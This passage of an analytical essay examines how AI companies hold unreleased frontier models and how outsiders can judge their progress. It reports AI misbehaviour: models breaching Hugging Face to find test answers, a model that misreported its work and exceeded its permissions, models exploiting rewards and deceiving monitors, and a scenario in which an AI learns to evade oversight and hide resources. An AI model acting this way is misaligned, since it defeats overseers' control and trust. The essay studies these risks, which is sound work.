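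The case for a wider reading starts from recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory introduction. It exempts a company's own model if the company uses it only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others, and if the use doesn't affect people's rights. This implies that the duties apply when an internal model is essential to something the company sells. The Commission took that view in its July 2025 guidelines.

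Suppose a company uses an unreleased model to write most of the code for the chatbot it sells in Europe. One could argue that the model is essential to the chatbot. The company could reply that human programmers could have done the same work more slowly, and that a recital helps interpret a law but can't create a duty. The guidelines don't bind the courts, so only the EU's Court of Justice could settle the question.

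The guidelines also treat a model's life as starting with its main pretraining run, and count everything the same developer later builds from that run as part of the same model. The duties may therefore cover both a version that a company sells in Europe and a stronger one it keeps for its own staff. A model from a new pretraining run would be separate, and the company would have to rely instead on the argument about essential processes.

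The wider reading fits the Act's purpose better, since a model that escapes from a laboratory can do harm before anyone sells it. But even under that reading, the Act would almost certainly not cover a developer that has no European customers or keeps all its models to itself.

### China

China controls public AI services more tightly than the EU or any American state. Since August 2023, a company has had to complete a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion or mobilise people. In practice, the company needs the regulator's approval to launch.

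A technical standard from February 2024 explains how to test a model. The company prepares at least 2,000 questions, and the model must give acceptable answers to at least 90% of a random sample of 1,000. Most of the risks the standard lists concern content, such as threats to the political system, discrimination and violations of privacy. A model could pass and still be good at hacking or evading its developer's control.

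The measures expressly exclude organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A Chinese company could therefore train a powerful model for its own research without filing anything under the measures. Separate rules have required labels on AI-generated text, images, sound and video since September 2025. Some labels are visible to users, and others are hidden in the file's data. The labels help people recognise AI-generated content but don't show how advanced the model that produced it is.

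In October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft would cover deploying restricted models abroad, but not foreigners' use of Chinese models through websites and apps. It would also exempt technology that is already public. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

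Like the American controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, these rules concern who may receive a technology. They could help the Chinese government learn which models are leaving the country, but a developer that kept its model in China would have nothing to register.

### South Korea and Britain

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. Its strictest safety duties start at 10²⁶ operations, the same figure used in the United States, and apply only to the most advanced systems with a wide effect on people's safety or rights. Companies with such systems must identify and reduce risks throughout the system's life and report the results to the science ministry. The law is written for businesses that develop and provide AI or use it in their services, so it's unclear whether it covers a model its developer never releases. The maximum fine is about $20,000, and the government promised not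 to impose fines for at least a year while companies adjust.

Britain relies on AI companies' voluntary cooperation. Its AI Security Institute has some of the best government testers in the world, and they have examined several companies' models before release, but the companies could withdraw that access. The government said in July 2024 that it would seek to place requirements on the developers of the most powerful models, but the institute still has no legal power to demand access to a model.

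### The Paris Call and the United Nations

On 9 November 2026 six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the signers promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to use outside testing "where appropriate". They set no deadlines and no common limit on risk.

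The alerts could be useful if companies send them, because a failure at one laboratory may soon happen at another. But the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call. Nearly all frontier developers are in the United States or China, and without those two countries the Call can't become the kind of common rule that slows everyone down in Gan's model. OpenAI and Anthropic had already accepted more detailed commitments under the EU's code of practice.

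Two weeks later, on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on all countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). A secretary-general can't impose such a framework, and Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to persuade Washington and Beijing to negotiate one.

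## How a company can hold a powerful model that the public does not know about

None of these laws makes a company tell the public about a model that only its own staff use. Every frontier model is used only internally at first, because the developer has to test it before deciding whether to sell it, and some are never released. How much this matters depends on how long the model stays internal and what the company does with it during that time.

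### From training to daily use

The best-documented example is Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. According to its system card, a document Anthropic published on the model's abilities and risks, early signs in training suggested that the model would be unusually capable. Anthropic therefore spent 24 hours checking whether an early version might damage the company's internal systems, which it had not done with any earlier model. The version passed, and staff began using it on 24 February 2026.

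Six weeks later, Anthropic was using the model heavily within the company, according to its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026). It used the model for coding, generating data and research, including work on training and security, sometimes with little human involvement. The model could run tasks on the company's computers but had no permission to manage who had access to what. At that point, only a few outside customers could use it.

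Many internal models are never candidates for release. Anthropic said it routinely trains "many different exploratory versions of models that we don't intend to release" (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). An unreleased model may be an experiment or a nearly finished product, and outsiders often can't tell which.

### Reasons to hold a model back

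Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers by itself. Anthropic gave a few partners access so they could use the model for defence. The company's safety policy did not require it to withhold the model.

OpenAI did something similar in 2019, when it initially withheld its GPT-2 model for fear of misuse (Fortune, *What Anthropic’s too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO*, 2026). The engineer Chip Huyen, quoted in The Decoder, thought at the time that the delay achieved little because others could easily copy the work. Few organisations can afford to copy a frontier model today, so withholding one probably delays others for longer than it did then.

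A large model is also expensive to serve. *Release tension* points out that Anthropic charged five times as much for Mythos Preview as for Opus 4.6, its best public model. It adds that the company was already limiting how much customers could use its chatbot at busy times. Restricting access let the company add customers only when it had the chips to serve them.

A company may also withhold its best model because rivals could use it to build their next one. Transformer's *A Fable about the future of power* calls profit the most obvious motive for withholding access. It adds that Anthropic's stated reason is to keep foreign adversaries from using Claude to catch up with America, and that some people suspect the company wants a lead large enough to let it pause later.

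A company can have several motives for withholding a model, so its stated reason is weak evidence of its real one. Mythos Preview's hacking abilities posed a serious danger, but withholding the model also saved scarce computing capacity.

### The argument of *AI Behind Closed Doors*

In April 2025, Stix and colleagues argued that AI policy focuses on release and leaves internal use largely unsupervised. Outsiders can test a model once it is on sale, but until then they depend on what the company tells them.

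The company also has less reason to make an internal model safe, since safeguards often make a model less useful and no customer will complain if they are missing. The model may need broad permissions to do its work, perhaps including permission to change the code that trains and monitors its successors. Stix and colleagues acknowledged that they had little public evidence about any of this.

They expected the gap between internal and public models to widen once AI did much of the research. They started from an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of performance to a third each year. Suppose AI researchers raise the yearly gain from a factor of 3 to a factor of 9. The time t needed to make what used to be a year's progress is then given by

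9^t = 3, so t = ½

Progress that used to take a year now takes six months. The speed has therefore doubled, although Stix and colleagues call this tripling the rate. At triple the speed, the yearly gain would be a factor of 27, and a year's progress would take four months.

The gap can therefore grow even if companies release models as promptly as before. With a constant deployment lag of six months, the public would be behind in algorithmic efficiency by a factor of about 1.7 at the old rate of progress and 3 at the new one.

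A company might eventually earn more by using its best model for research than by selling access to it. It would then have little reason to release anything until it had won the race. The company Safe Superintelligence already says that its only product will be a safe superintelligence, which implies that it will keep every earlier model to itself.

### Two ways it could go wrong

In the report's loss-of-control scenario, a company tells an AI system to improve its AI research. The system soon cuts the cost of training to a third, so the company gives it harder tasks, more compute and more freedom. Ethics reviews, legal checks and arguments over its objectives slow it down. Whenever it quietly works around one of these obstacles, it gets more done, and training rewards the result. Over time it learns to gather resources, avoid oversight and hide both from its developers. By the time they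 find out, copies are running throughout the company, and staff may be unable to regain control.

Anthropic's experience with Mythos Preview partly supports the early steps of the scenario. The system card reports that Anthropic's models occasionally took forbidden actions and, even more rarely, seemed to hide them. But staff noticed, and the company found no sign that the model had dangerous long-term goals. The scenario requires a system that can hide such goals for months while people look for them.

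In the other scenario, the AI does what its owners want. An executive and a few trusted researchers get unrestricted access to their company's next model and use it to plan, persuade and hack. A traditional coup needs many people, any of whom might refuse or expose the plan. With enough capable AI workers, a small group could stage a coup without those people. Stix and colleagues argue that outsiders might get no warning, because the progress could come from better software running on chips the company already owned.

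Whether a company can keep a powerful model secret depends on how far software can advance without more hardware. If researchers keep needing larger experiments to find better methods, the company will have to buy more chips and electricity, which are hard to hide.

### What Stix and colleagues proposed

The report recommends that companies:

- test each system for scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of its own goals, before staff start using it
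- decide who may use the system and for what, with wider access only for people who need it
- create a team to monitor internal use and a board to supervise decisions about it
- share the system's abilities, test results and safety measures with selected staff and government agencies
- prepare emergency plans with governments.

These measures would catch honest mistakes better than deliberate secrecy, because the company would carry them out itself. Stix and colleagues suggest that governments could offer energy and better security in exchange for information. Compulsion also has precedents, since laboratories that handle dangerous germs or new chemicals must follow safety rules even if their work never leads to a product. The confidential summaries that California now requires are a weak version of the proposed reports to government.

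### The pressure to release

The main objection is that companies can't afford to keep their best models to themselves. Training is expensive, and an unreleased model brings in no sales. A rival that releases a slightly weaker model may take the customers.

OpenAI and Anthropic have often behaved as this objection predicts. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models* describes two weeks in which both companies warned that AI was outpacing regulation, released their most powerful models yet and filed confidentially for share offerings. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that in September 2026 both were still trying to convince investors that they were growing fast while assuring governments that their models were safe.

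Companies need revenue, so they probably won't stop selling advanced models soon. But they could earn that revenue from a restricted model while their own staff use a less restricted or more capable one. In June 2026, Anthropic released one new model in two forms. Fable 5, for general use, had safeguards that blocked high-risk work in areas such as biology and hacking. Mythos 5 lacked those safeguards, and only a few trusted partners could use it.

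A chip that is running a model for customers can't run experiments at the same time, so whether a company eventually stops selling its best models will depend on which use of its chips earns more.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Outsiders learned of Mythos by accident. In March 2026, a few weeks after Anthropic's staff started using the model, Fortune reported on blog posts about it, which the company had left in a publicly accessible data store. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April and gave selected partners access.

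Anthropic had never formally planned to make this version generally available, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). News coverage was therefore slightly misleading when it presented the decision as a cancelled release. Anthropic announced Fable 5, a public model of the same class, on 9 June.

### The Hugging Face breach

In mid-July 2026 Hugging Face reported that autonomous AI agents had broken into its systems. The company didn't know which model the agents used, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). On 21 July OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models were responsible. They had been looking for the answers to an internal test of hacking ability.

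One of the two models was GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI described the other as "an even more capable pre-release model", which made it sound like an upcoming product. A week later, OpenAI clarified that it was an internal research prototype that the company had never intended to release and had since deactivated.

For the test, OpenAI had made the models less likely to refuse hacking tasks. That is a sensible way to measure the worst a model can do, but it also confirms Stix and colleagues' suspicion that internal models may run with weaker safeguards than public ones. OpenAI was never going to sell this model, so commercial pressure had no bearing on when the public would see it. The public learned of it only because it had attacked another company, and Hugging Face could not identify the model on its own.

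### Anthropic's Model 2

The closest match to Stix and colleagues' prediction is a model that Anthropic disclosed in a risk report on 14 August 2026. Anthropic called it Model 2 and said that staff used it heavily for coding, data generation and work as an agent. The company had no plans to release it.

Anthropic described Model 2 as "somewhat more capable" than Mythos 5, according to passages quoted by thezvi (2026) in *Anthropic Risk Report*, and said the improvement was smaller than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. The company also said it was less sure of this assessment than of those in earlier reports, because its most concrete tests had become too easy to measure further gains.

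The same report revealed two failures in Anthropic's internal safeguards. Its filters against helping with biological weapons did not cover 133 million chats with contractors over eleven months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Agents with access to sensitive resources had also run without monitoring or restrictions. Anthropic disclosed both failures itself, and outsiders have no comparable list for companies that publish less.

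There is less evidence that automated research is widening the gap. In April, Anthropic attributed the unusually large improvement in Mythos Preview to factors other than AI-accelerated research, but it was less confident about this than it had been for any earlier model. By August, it was seeing signs that AI was speeding up its research.

### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra

On the night of 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in an upcoming model called Astra. It disclosed this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI delayed the model for more safety work and began releasing it as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, starting with a limited set of organisations.

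OpenAI had planned to release the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October but announced on 28 September that it had shelved the model. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests. It sometimes misreported what it had done and tended to go beyond the tasks it had permission to do.

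Shelving a nearly finished product while preparing to sell shares is good evidence that commercial pressure doesn't always determine what a company releases. But withholding a product protects customers more clearly than it protects anyone else. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the company sets a particularly high bar for models it releases to users, and a model that misses that bar might still be in use internally.

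### The mathematical proofs and the Axios report

In autumn 2026 the public learned about unreleased models from their results. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped prove hundreds of other results. Mathematicians can check a proof without access to the model that found it, so a company can show what a model can do without releasing it. But people can't tell from a proof when the company trained the model or how well it does other work.

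On 24 November Axios published a report based on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with discussions inside OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Daily Sabah's summary, employees were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and some wanted to stop training new ones. They worried that models were learning to exploit the way training rewards them, and that the most advanced ones gave deceptive explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous* reports that in some tests the systems had been difficult or even impossible to control.

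Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* adds that the unreleased models were reportedly far more capable than the public ones. One option under discussion was to offer them only through business, scientific and mathematical applications. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back releases even if doing so hurt the company. Anthropic had also delayed the pretraining of a recent model to improve security. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

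Two dozen sources are a lot for a story about confidential work, but employees who talk to journalists are probably more worried than their colleagues. The proofs support the claim that unreleased models are very capable, at least in mathematics. Outsiders can't check most of the claims about deception and control, although the Hugging Face breach and the tests of GPT-6.1 Astra make them more believable.

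The report also suggests that a model used by hundreds of employees is hard to keep secret for long. In Stix and colleagues' scenario of a power grab, only a handful of people know what the model can do, which would leave far fewer people who could reveal it.

### How long is the deployment lag?

The dated cases from 2026 look like this:

| Model | Existed by | How outsiders learned of it | Public release | Known lag |
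|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 24 February | Accidental leak in March | None; selected partners from 7 April | 6 weeks to partners |
| OpenAI's research prototype | Mid-July | OpenAI's statement of 21 July, after the breach | None; deactivated | No release |
| Anthropic's Model 2 | Probably 15 July | Anthropic's risk report of 14 August | None planned | No release |
| GPT-6 Astra | Early August | OpenAI's statement of 7 August | From 3 September | At least 4 weeks |
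| GPT-6.1 Astra | September | OpenAI's announcement of 28 September | Shelved | No release |
| Models behind the proofs | Unknown | Results in autumn | None by 24 November | Unknown |

The date for Model 2 is inferred from the risk report, which covers the period up to 15 July. If that date is right, Anthropic had the model for at least a month before the public heard of it.

Stix and colleagues collected a few older examples. OpenAI had GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it in March 2023. It finished Voice Engine, a system that imitates voices, in late 2022 and made it public in early 2024. According to an Anthropic employee, Anthropic had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT's release.

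For a frontier model that reaches the public, a reasonable estimate of the lag before release is one to six months. That range rests on very few cases, all from two companies, and both ends are uncertain. GPT-6 Astra must have existed for some time before OpenAI's tests in early August, so its four-week lag is a minimum. The six weeks for Mythos Preview run only to its release to partners, and an even smaller group had access earlier. Companies also keep changing a model after staff begin using it, so the version they sell may be newer than the lag suggests.

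An average of the known lags would underestimate how long companies keep models to themselves, because it leaves out models they never release and cannot include models that are still secret.

Judging by the 2026 figures, lags may have become shorter since GPT-4, as one would expect if competition pushes companies to release quickly. But a shorter lag can hide just as much progress if research has sped up. If progress were now a little over four times as fast as in 2022, six weeks would hide as much as six months did then.

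## How well outsiders can judge how close a company is

To judge how close a company is to advanced AI, an outsider has to estimate how capable its best model is, how fast the company is improving it and how much further it has to go. Anyone can test a released model, but companies hold most of the evidence about unreleased models and the speed of research, and they decide what to publish and when. Even their own staff can only guess how much further they have to go.

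| Evidence | What it can show | When it arrives | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test scores of released models | How models compare on well-defined tasks | Days after release, often months after staff began using the model | Anyone with access to the model |
| System cards | The developer's own test results | Usually on the day of release | The developer |
| Company research posts | Trends inside the company | Months or years later | The developer |
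| Outside evaluators' reports | Unreleased models and the pace of research | A week to four months later | The evaluator, but the developer may redact |
| Former staff and leaks | Fragments about unreleased models, and what worries employees | Unpredictably | Employees and journalists |
| Securities filings | Spending, contracts and risks to investors | Every quarter, and within four business days for some events | The developer, which investors can sue |

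### Test scores

Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks (standard sets of tasks for testing models) into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-5 scored 150.0 in August 2025, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 155.1 that December, and GPT-5.4 Pro scored 158.6 in March 2026. The error ranges of the last two scores overlap, so the index is better for measuring progress over a year than for detecting a recent speedup.

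METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, estimates the length of programming task a model can complete, measured by how long a human would take. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours, according to *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). It was difficult to put an upper limit on the model's ability because it had solved some of METR's hardest tasks. This difficulty remained in November, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

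High scores can also exaggerate how useful a model is. METR's *Notes* describe a study in which software maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written code that passed a popular benchmark's tests. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, a November report on its own laboratory, estimates that agents completed 35% of the research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, up from 13% in March. OpenAI warned that part of the rise could reflect a change in which tasks staff delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026).

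Naam uses figures like these in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* to argue that influential benchmarks and forecasts badly overstate what AI can do in real work. He has a good case about AI's current ability, but a success rate that nearly triples in seven months does not suggest slow progress.

### What companies publish about themselves

The developer chooses which tests go into a system card and how to describe the results, but a careful reader can still learn a lot from one. thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic had already estimated in its system cards that its progress had sped up by a factor of at least 1.5, and then about 1.7. Many people were still surprised when METR reached a similar estimate in November.

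The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, used 100 questions to score how much 13 companies disclose about their flagship models. The average score was 41, down from 58 in 2024, but the researchers had changed the questions and added companies, so the drop doesn't precisely measure a change in openness. IBM scored 95, Anthropic 46, Google 41, OpenAI 35, Meta 31 and xAI 14. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their compute and how people use their models.

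The AI Safety Index comes from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI. In December 2025 its panel of experts gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and xAI, Meta and three Chinese companies a D or D−. The grades also cover safety practices and planning, so they measure openness less directly. Both indices rely mainly on what companies publish or choose to tell the researchers, so a company could score well while keeping its best model secret.

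### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best outside evidence about unreleased models comes from METR's investigation of Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, who held about 15 interviews. They also saw internal data on test scores, compute, staffing and the use of AI. Anthropic did not pay METR but supplied free use of its models.

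METR's main measure was the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. It guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, but thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025.

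The index included three unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives their codenames as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and says their training ended between July and October. These models make a big difference to the result. According to thezvi, with only public models one could argue that Claude Mythos was a single jump and that the pace had otherwise stayed the same.

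The headline estimate is uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR also lacked unrestricted access to the unreleased models. Employees using the best of these models reported being about 12 times as productive on average, but such impressions are poor evidence. In a 2025 METR experiment, experienced programmers believed AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower.

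*nostalgebraist's Shortform* (nostalgebraist, 2024), a thread the blogger still adds to, observes that OpenAI's scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced models trained to reason at length before answering. Anthropic's similar change came in late 2025. Perhaps Anthropic got the same one-off benefit a year later, with little help from AI researchers. This explanation would fit the public scores about as well as METR's does.

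Anthropic's internal evidence might settle the matter, but outsiders can't see most of it. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence its evaluators found most informative. METR could publish its broad conclusions freely, but it concedes that the public has to rely on METR's judgement far more than is ideal. That concession comes from a summary reprinted in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*.

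An evaluator with access can correct a company's account of its own models and risks. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a weak staff survey. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's models as of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. The review became public on 5 November, nearly four months after that date.

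Access also depends on the company's goodwill. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, but any of them could decline next time. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* reports that METR's money comes mainly from private philanthropies and that the major AI companies give it free computing credits. Those credits are a reason for some caution, although METR has been willing to criticise Anthropic.

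### Former staff, leaks and confidentiality agreements

Leaks revealed Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and the debates inside OpenAI and Anthropic in November. Leaks are most useful for showing that something exists or that staff are worried about it. They rarely include enough data to show how capable a model is.

Departures reveal less, because a researcher may leave over a safety concern, a better offer or a quarrel with a manager, and outsiders often can't tell which. A former employee's knowledge also goes out of date quickly. Anthropic finished training Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4 within about four months, so someone who left after the first was finished might have known little about the other two.

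Employees of AI companies normally sign agreements not to reveal confidential information. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had also told departing employees they could lose shares they had already earned unless they signed a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, who now leads the AI Futures Project, refused to sign. OpenAI then released most former staff from the promise and said it would not take anyone's shares. Ordinary confidentiality agreements remain, and the whistleblower laws in California and Illinois make only limited exceptions to them.

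### What a stock market listing adds

Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026. It must now publish accounts every quarter and report certain important events within days. These filings should give outsiders better figures for its revenue, research spending and long-term contracts for compute. An unexpected jump in spending on chips could be a sign that it is planning a much larger model.

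Filings are a poor guide to capability, though. Under American law, a listed company can usually stay silent about an unreleased model unless a specific rule requires disclosure or its silence would make its other statements misleading. Anthropic wrote in its prospectus that its public call for a slowdown "does not describe our own model development or release timelines" (quoted in thezvi, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

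A stock market listing can discourage openness. Investors can sue over a misleading prospectus, and if Anthropic published an important internal measurement soon after selling shares, they might ask why the prospectus had left it out. Anthropic still published a major internal data series on 4 December, though thezvi had expected it to wait until at least 14 December, when restrictions on its communications after the share sale would end.

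### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

Anthropic was responding to OpenAI. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, disclosed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* how well the company's models since GPT-3.5 had done at the basic task of pretraining. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, called this rare transparency for a company that keeps its models closed.

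Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token of a text it has not seen before. For a text of T tokens,

loss = −(1/T) × the sum of ln p over all the tokens

where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If the model always gave the right token a probability of one half, its loss would be ln 2, or about 0.69. A perfect prediction would give a loss of zero, but no model can achieve that on real text, because some of it is unpredictable. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so "log-perplexity" is another name for loss.

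OpenAI tested its models on its own computer code, which it had kept out of their training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A newer model, at about 0.76, began producing major mathematical results. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, the typical probability the models gave to the right token rose from 37% to 40% and then 47%. These improvements are more significant than they look because even a weak model predicts the easy tokens well. The remaining gains come from harder ones, such as a line of code that makes sense only to someone who understands the whole program.

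Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, plotted the losses against the models' release dates for METR. They then fitted two straight lines joined at a break point and left out an unreleased model that OpenAI had put on its chart. The best fit had its break in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before that date and 0.156 a year after it:

0.156 ÷ 0.022 ≈ 7.1

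A fall of 0.1 would take about four and a half years at the old rate, but less than eight months at the new one.

METR later gave a range of four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). The second line covers less than a year and only a few models. Release dates can also distort the slope, since a company may finish one model long before releasing it and rush out the next. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve could be an artefact of the measurement. OpenAI's change after GPT-4 in how it cuts text into tokens is one possible cause, but it came well before 2026, so it can't easily explain a break in February.

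### What outsiders had missed

OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly changed from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-5.2 in December 2025. Its products improved greatly over those years, but mostly because of later stages of training. Then pretraining suddenly started improving again. Outsiders could not measure either the standstill or the recovery, and public capability indices show no matching change in trend in early 2026.

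Outsiders did have hints about OpenAI's progress. When the company released GPT-5.5 in the spring, its chief scientist, Pachocki, promised "extremely significant improvements in the medium term", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist says AI progress has been "surprisingly slow"*. Its president, Greg Brockman, said the model was the result of two years of research. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that METR should have given more weight to such public information. On this view, OpenAI fixed its problems with pretraining, applied two years of ordinary human research at once and then used more compute.

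OpenAI similarly attributes the acceleration mainly to long-term research and investment in compute, and a smaller part to automation. But it says AI has made meaningful contributions to the design of the most recent models. Infobae reports that the pretraining researchers credited people with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but that some of the main ideas behind GPT-6.2 Astra came from conversations with OpenAI's coding agent.

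A plausible reason the capability indices show no break is that, as METR's researchers suggest, models also differ in how well they use a long answer to reason towards a solution. This skill raises benchmark scores, but loss does not measure it. If OpenAI's models improved mainly in reasoning before 2026 and mainly in pretraining afterwards, their benchmark scores could have risen steadily throughout.

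Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, makes a related point. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published his company's loss curve but warned that loss misses the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns from rewards. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports his figures for four OpenAI models:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
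|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models have almost the same loss but very different scores. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss, yet it scores below o1 and o3. Someone who judged OpenAI's progress from loss alone would have thought o3 was less advanced than GPT-4.5.

Kaplan also revealed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the American state laws and the FRONTIER Act. Some were trained with far fewer. An outsider might easily have assumed that nearly every leading model was above the threshold.

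Comparing companies by loss is harder than following one company over time, because each company uses its own test text and splits it into tokens in its own way. Microsoft could compare its model directly with OpenAI's because it had access to OpenAI's test data and uses the same tokens. Its MAI-2 Base scored 0.819, close to the score of the model underlying GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's, and Techkoll notes that the two companies' losses are not directly comparable.

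### Google DeepMind's two statements

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, AI wrote most of the company's production code, but a human had to steer or contribute to about 88% of the changes. An internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate, although Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

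On 29 November, The News International reported on an interview with Koray Kavukcuoglu, whom it described as DeepMind's chief. He said recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps build its successors, was a major factor in the lab's recent gains.

Both statements could be true, even though they seem to conflict. DeepMind released two more Gemini 4 models after its October report, so Kavukcuoglu may have had newer results in mind. AI could also be doing a lot of the work without increasing the overall pace. In Bostrom's fraction, the rate of progress depends on effort divided by difficulty. If AI doubles the effective research effort just as the remaining problems become twice as hard, the pace stays the same, but without AI it would have halved.

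A dated list of DeepMind's index scores, including those of unreleased models, would show whether the pace changed after October. To find the cause, outsiders would also need to know how much compute went into each model. Suppose that each year training compute used to grow fourfold and better methods made each operation three times as productive, for a combined gain of 12 times. If the combined gain rose to 24 times while compute still grew fourfold, better methods would account for a factor of six. Research would then be running about 1.6 times as fast, since ln 6 ÷ ln 3 ≈ 1.63.

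Faster progress at a company wouldn't show that AI was responsible, because the company might have hired more researchers or given them more chips for experiments. The most convincing test would be to choose some projects at random, withhold the newest AI from them for a few months and compare the results with those of other projects. Companies in a race are unlikely to agree to that. OpenAI tried a simpler method, asking its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's compute. This shows that they value the agents highly, but it doesn't measure how much faster the models are improving.

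### A forecast that depends on one company

On 10 November 2026, the AI Futures Project sharply shortened its forecasts in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All its forecasters now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, the forecaster who expected it soonest gave only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. They put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at between 35% and 65%.

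AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had already moved Kokotajlo's median date for a less demanding milestone, fully automated coding, from late 2029 to mid-2028. The forecasts originally relied on METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete, but the main evidence for the November change was an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory. The November update appeared five days after METR's report on Anthropic, so the laboratory is very likely Anthropic.

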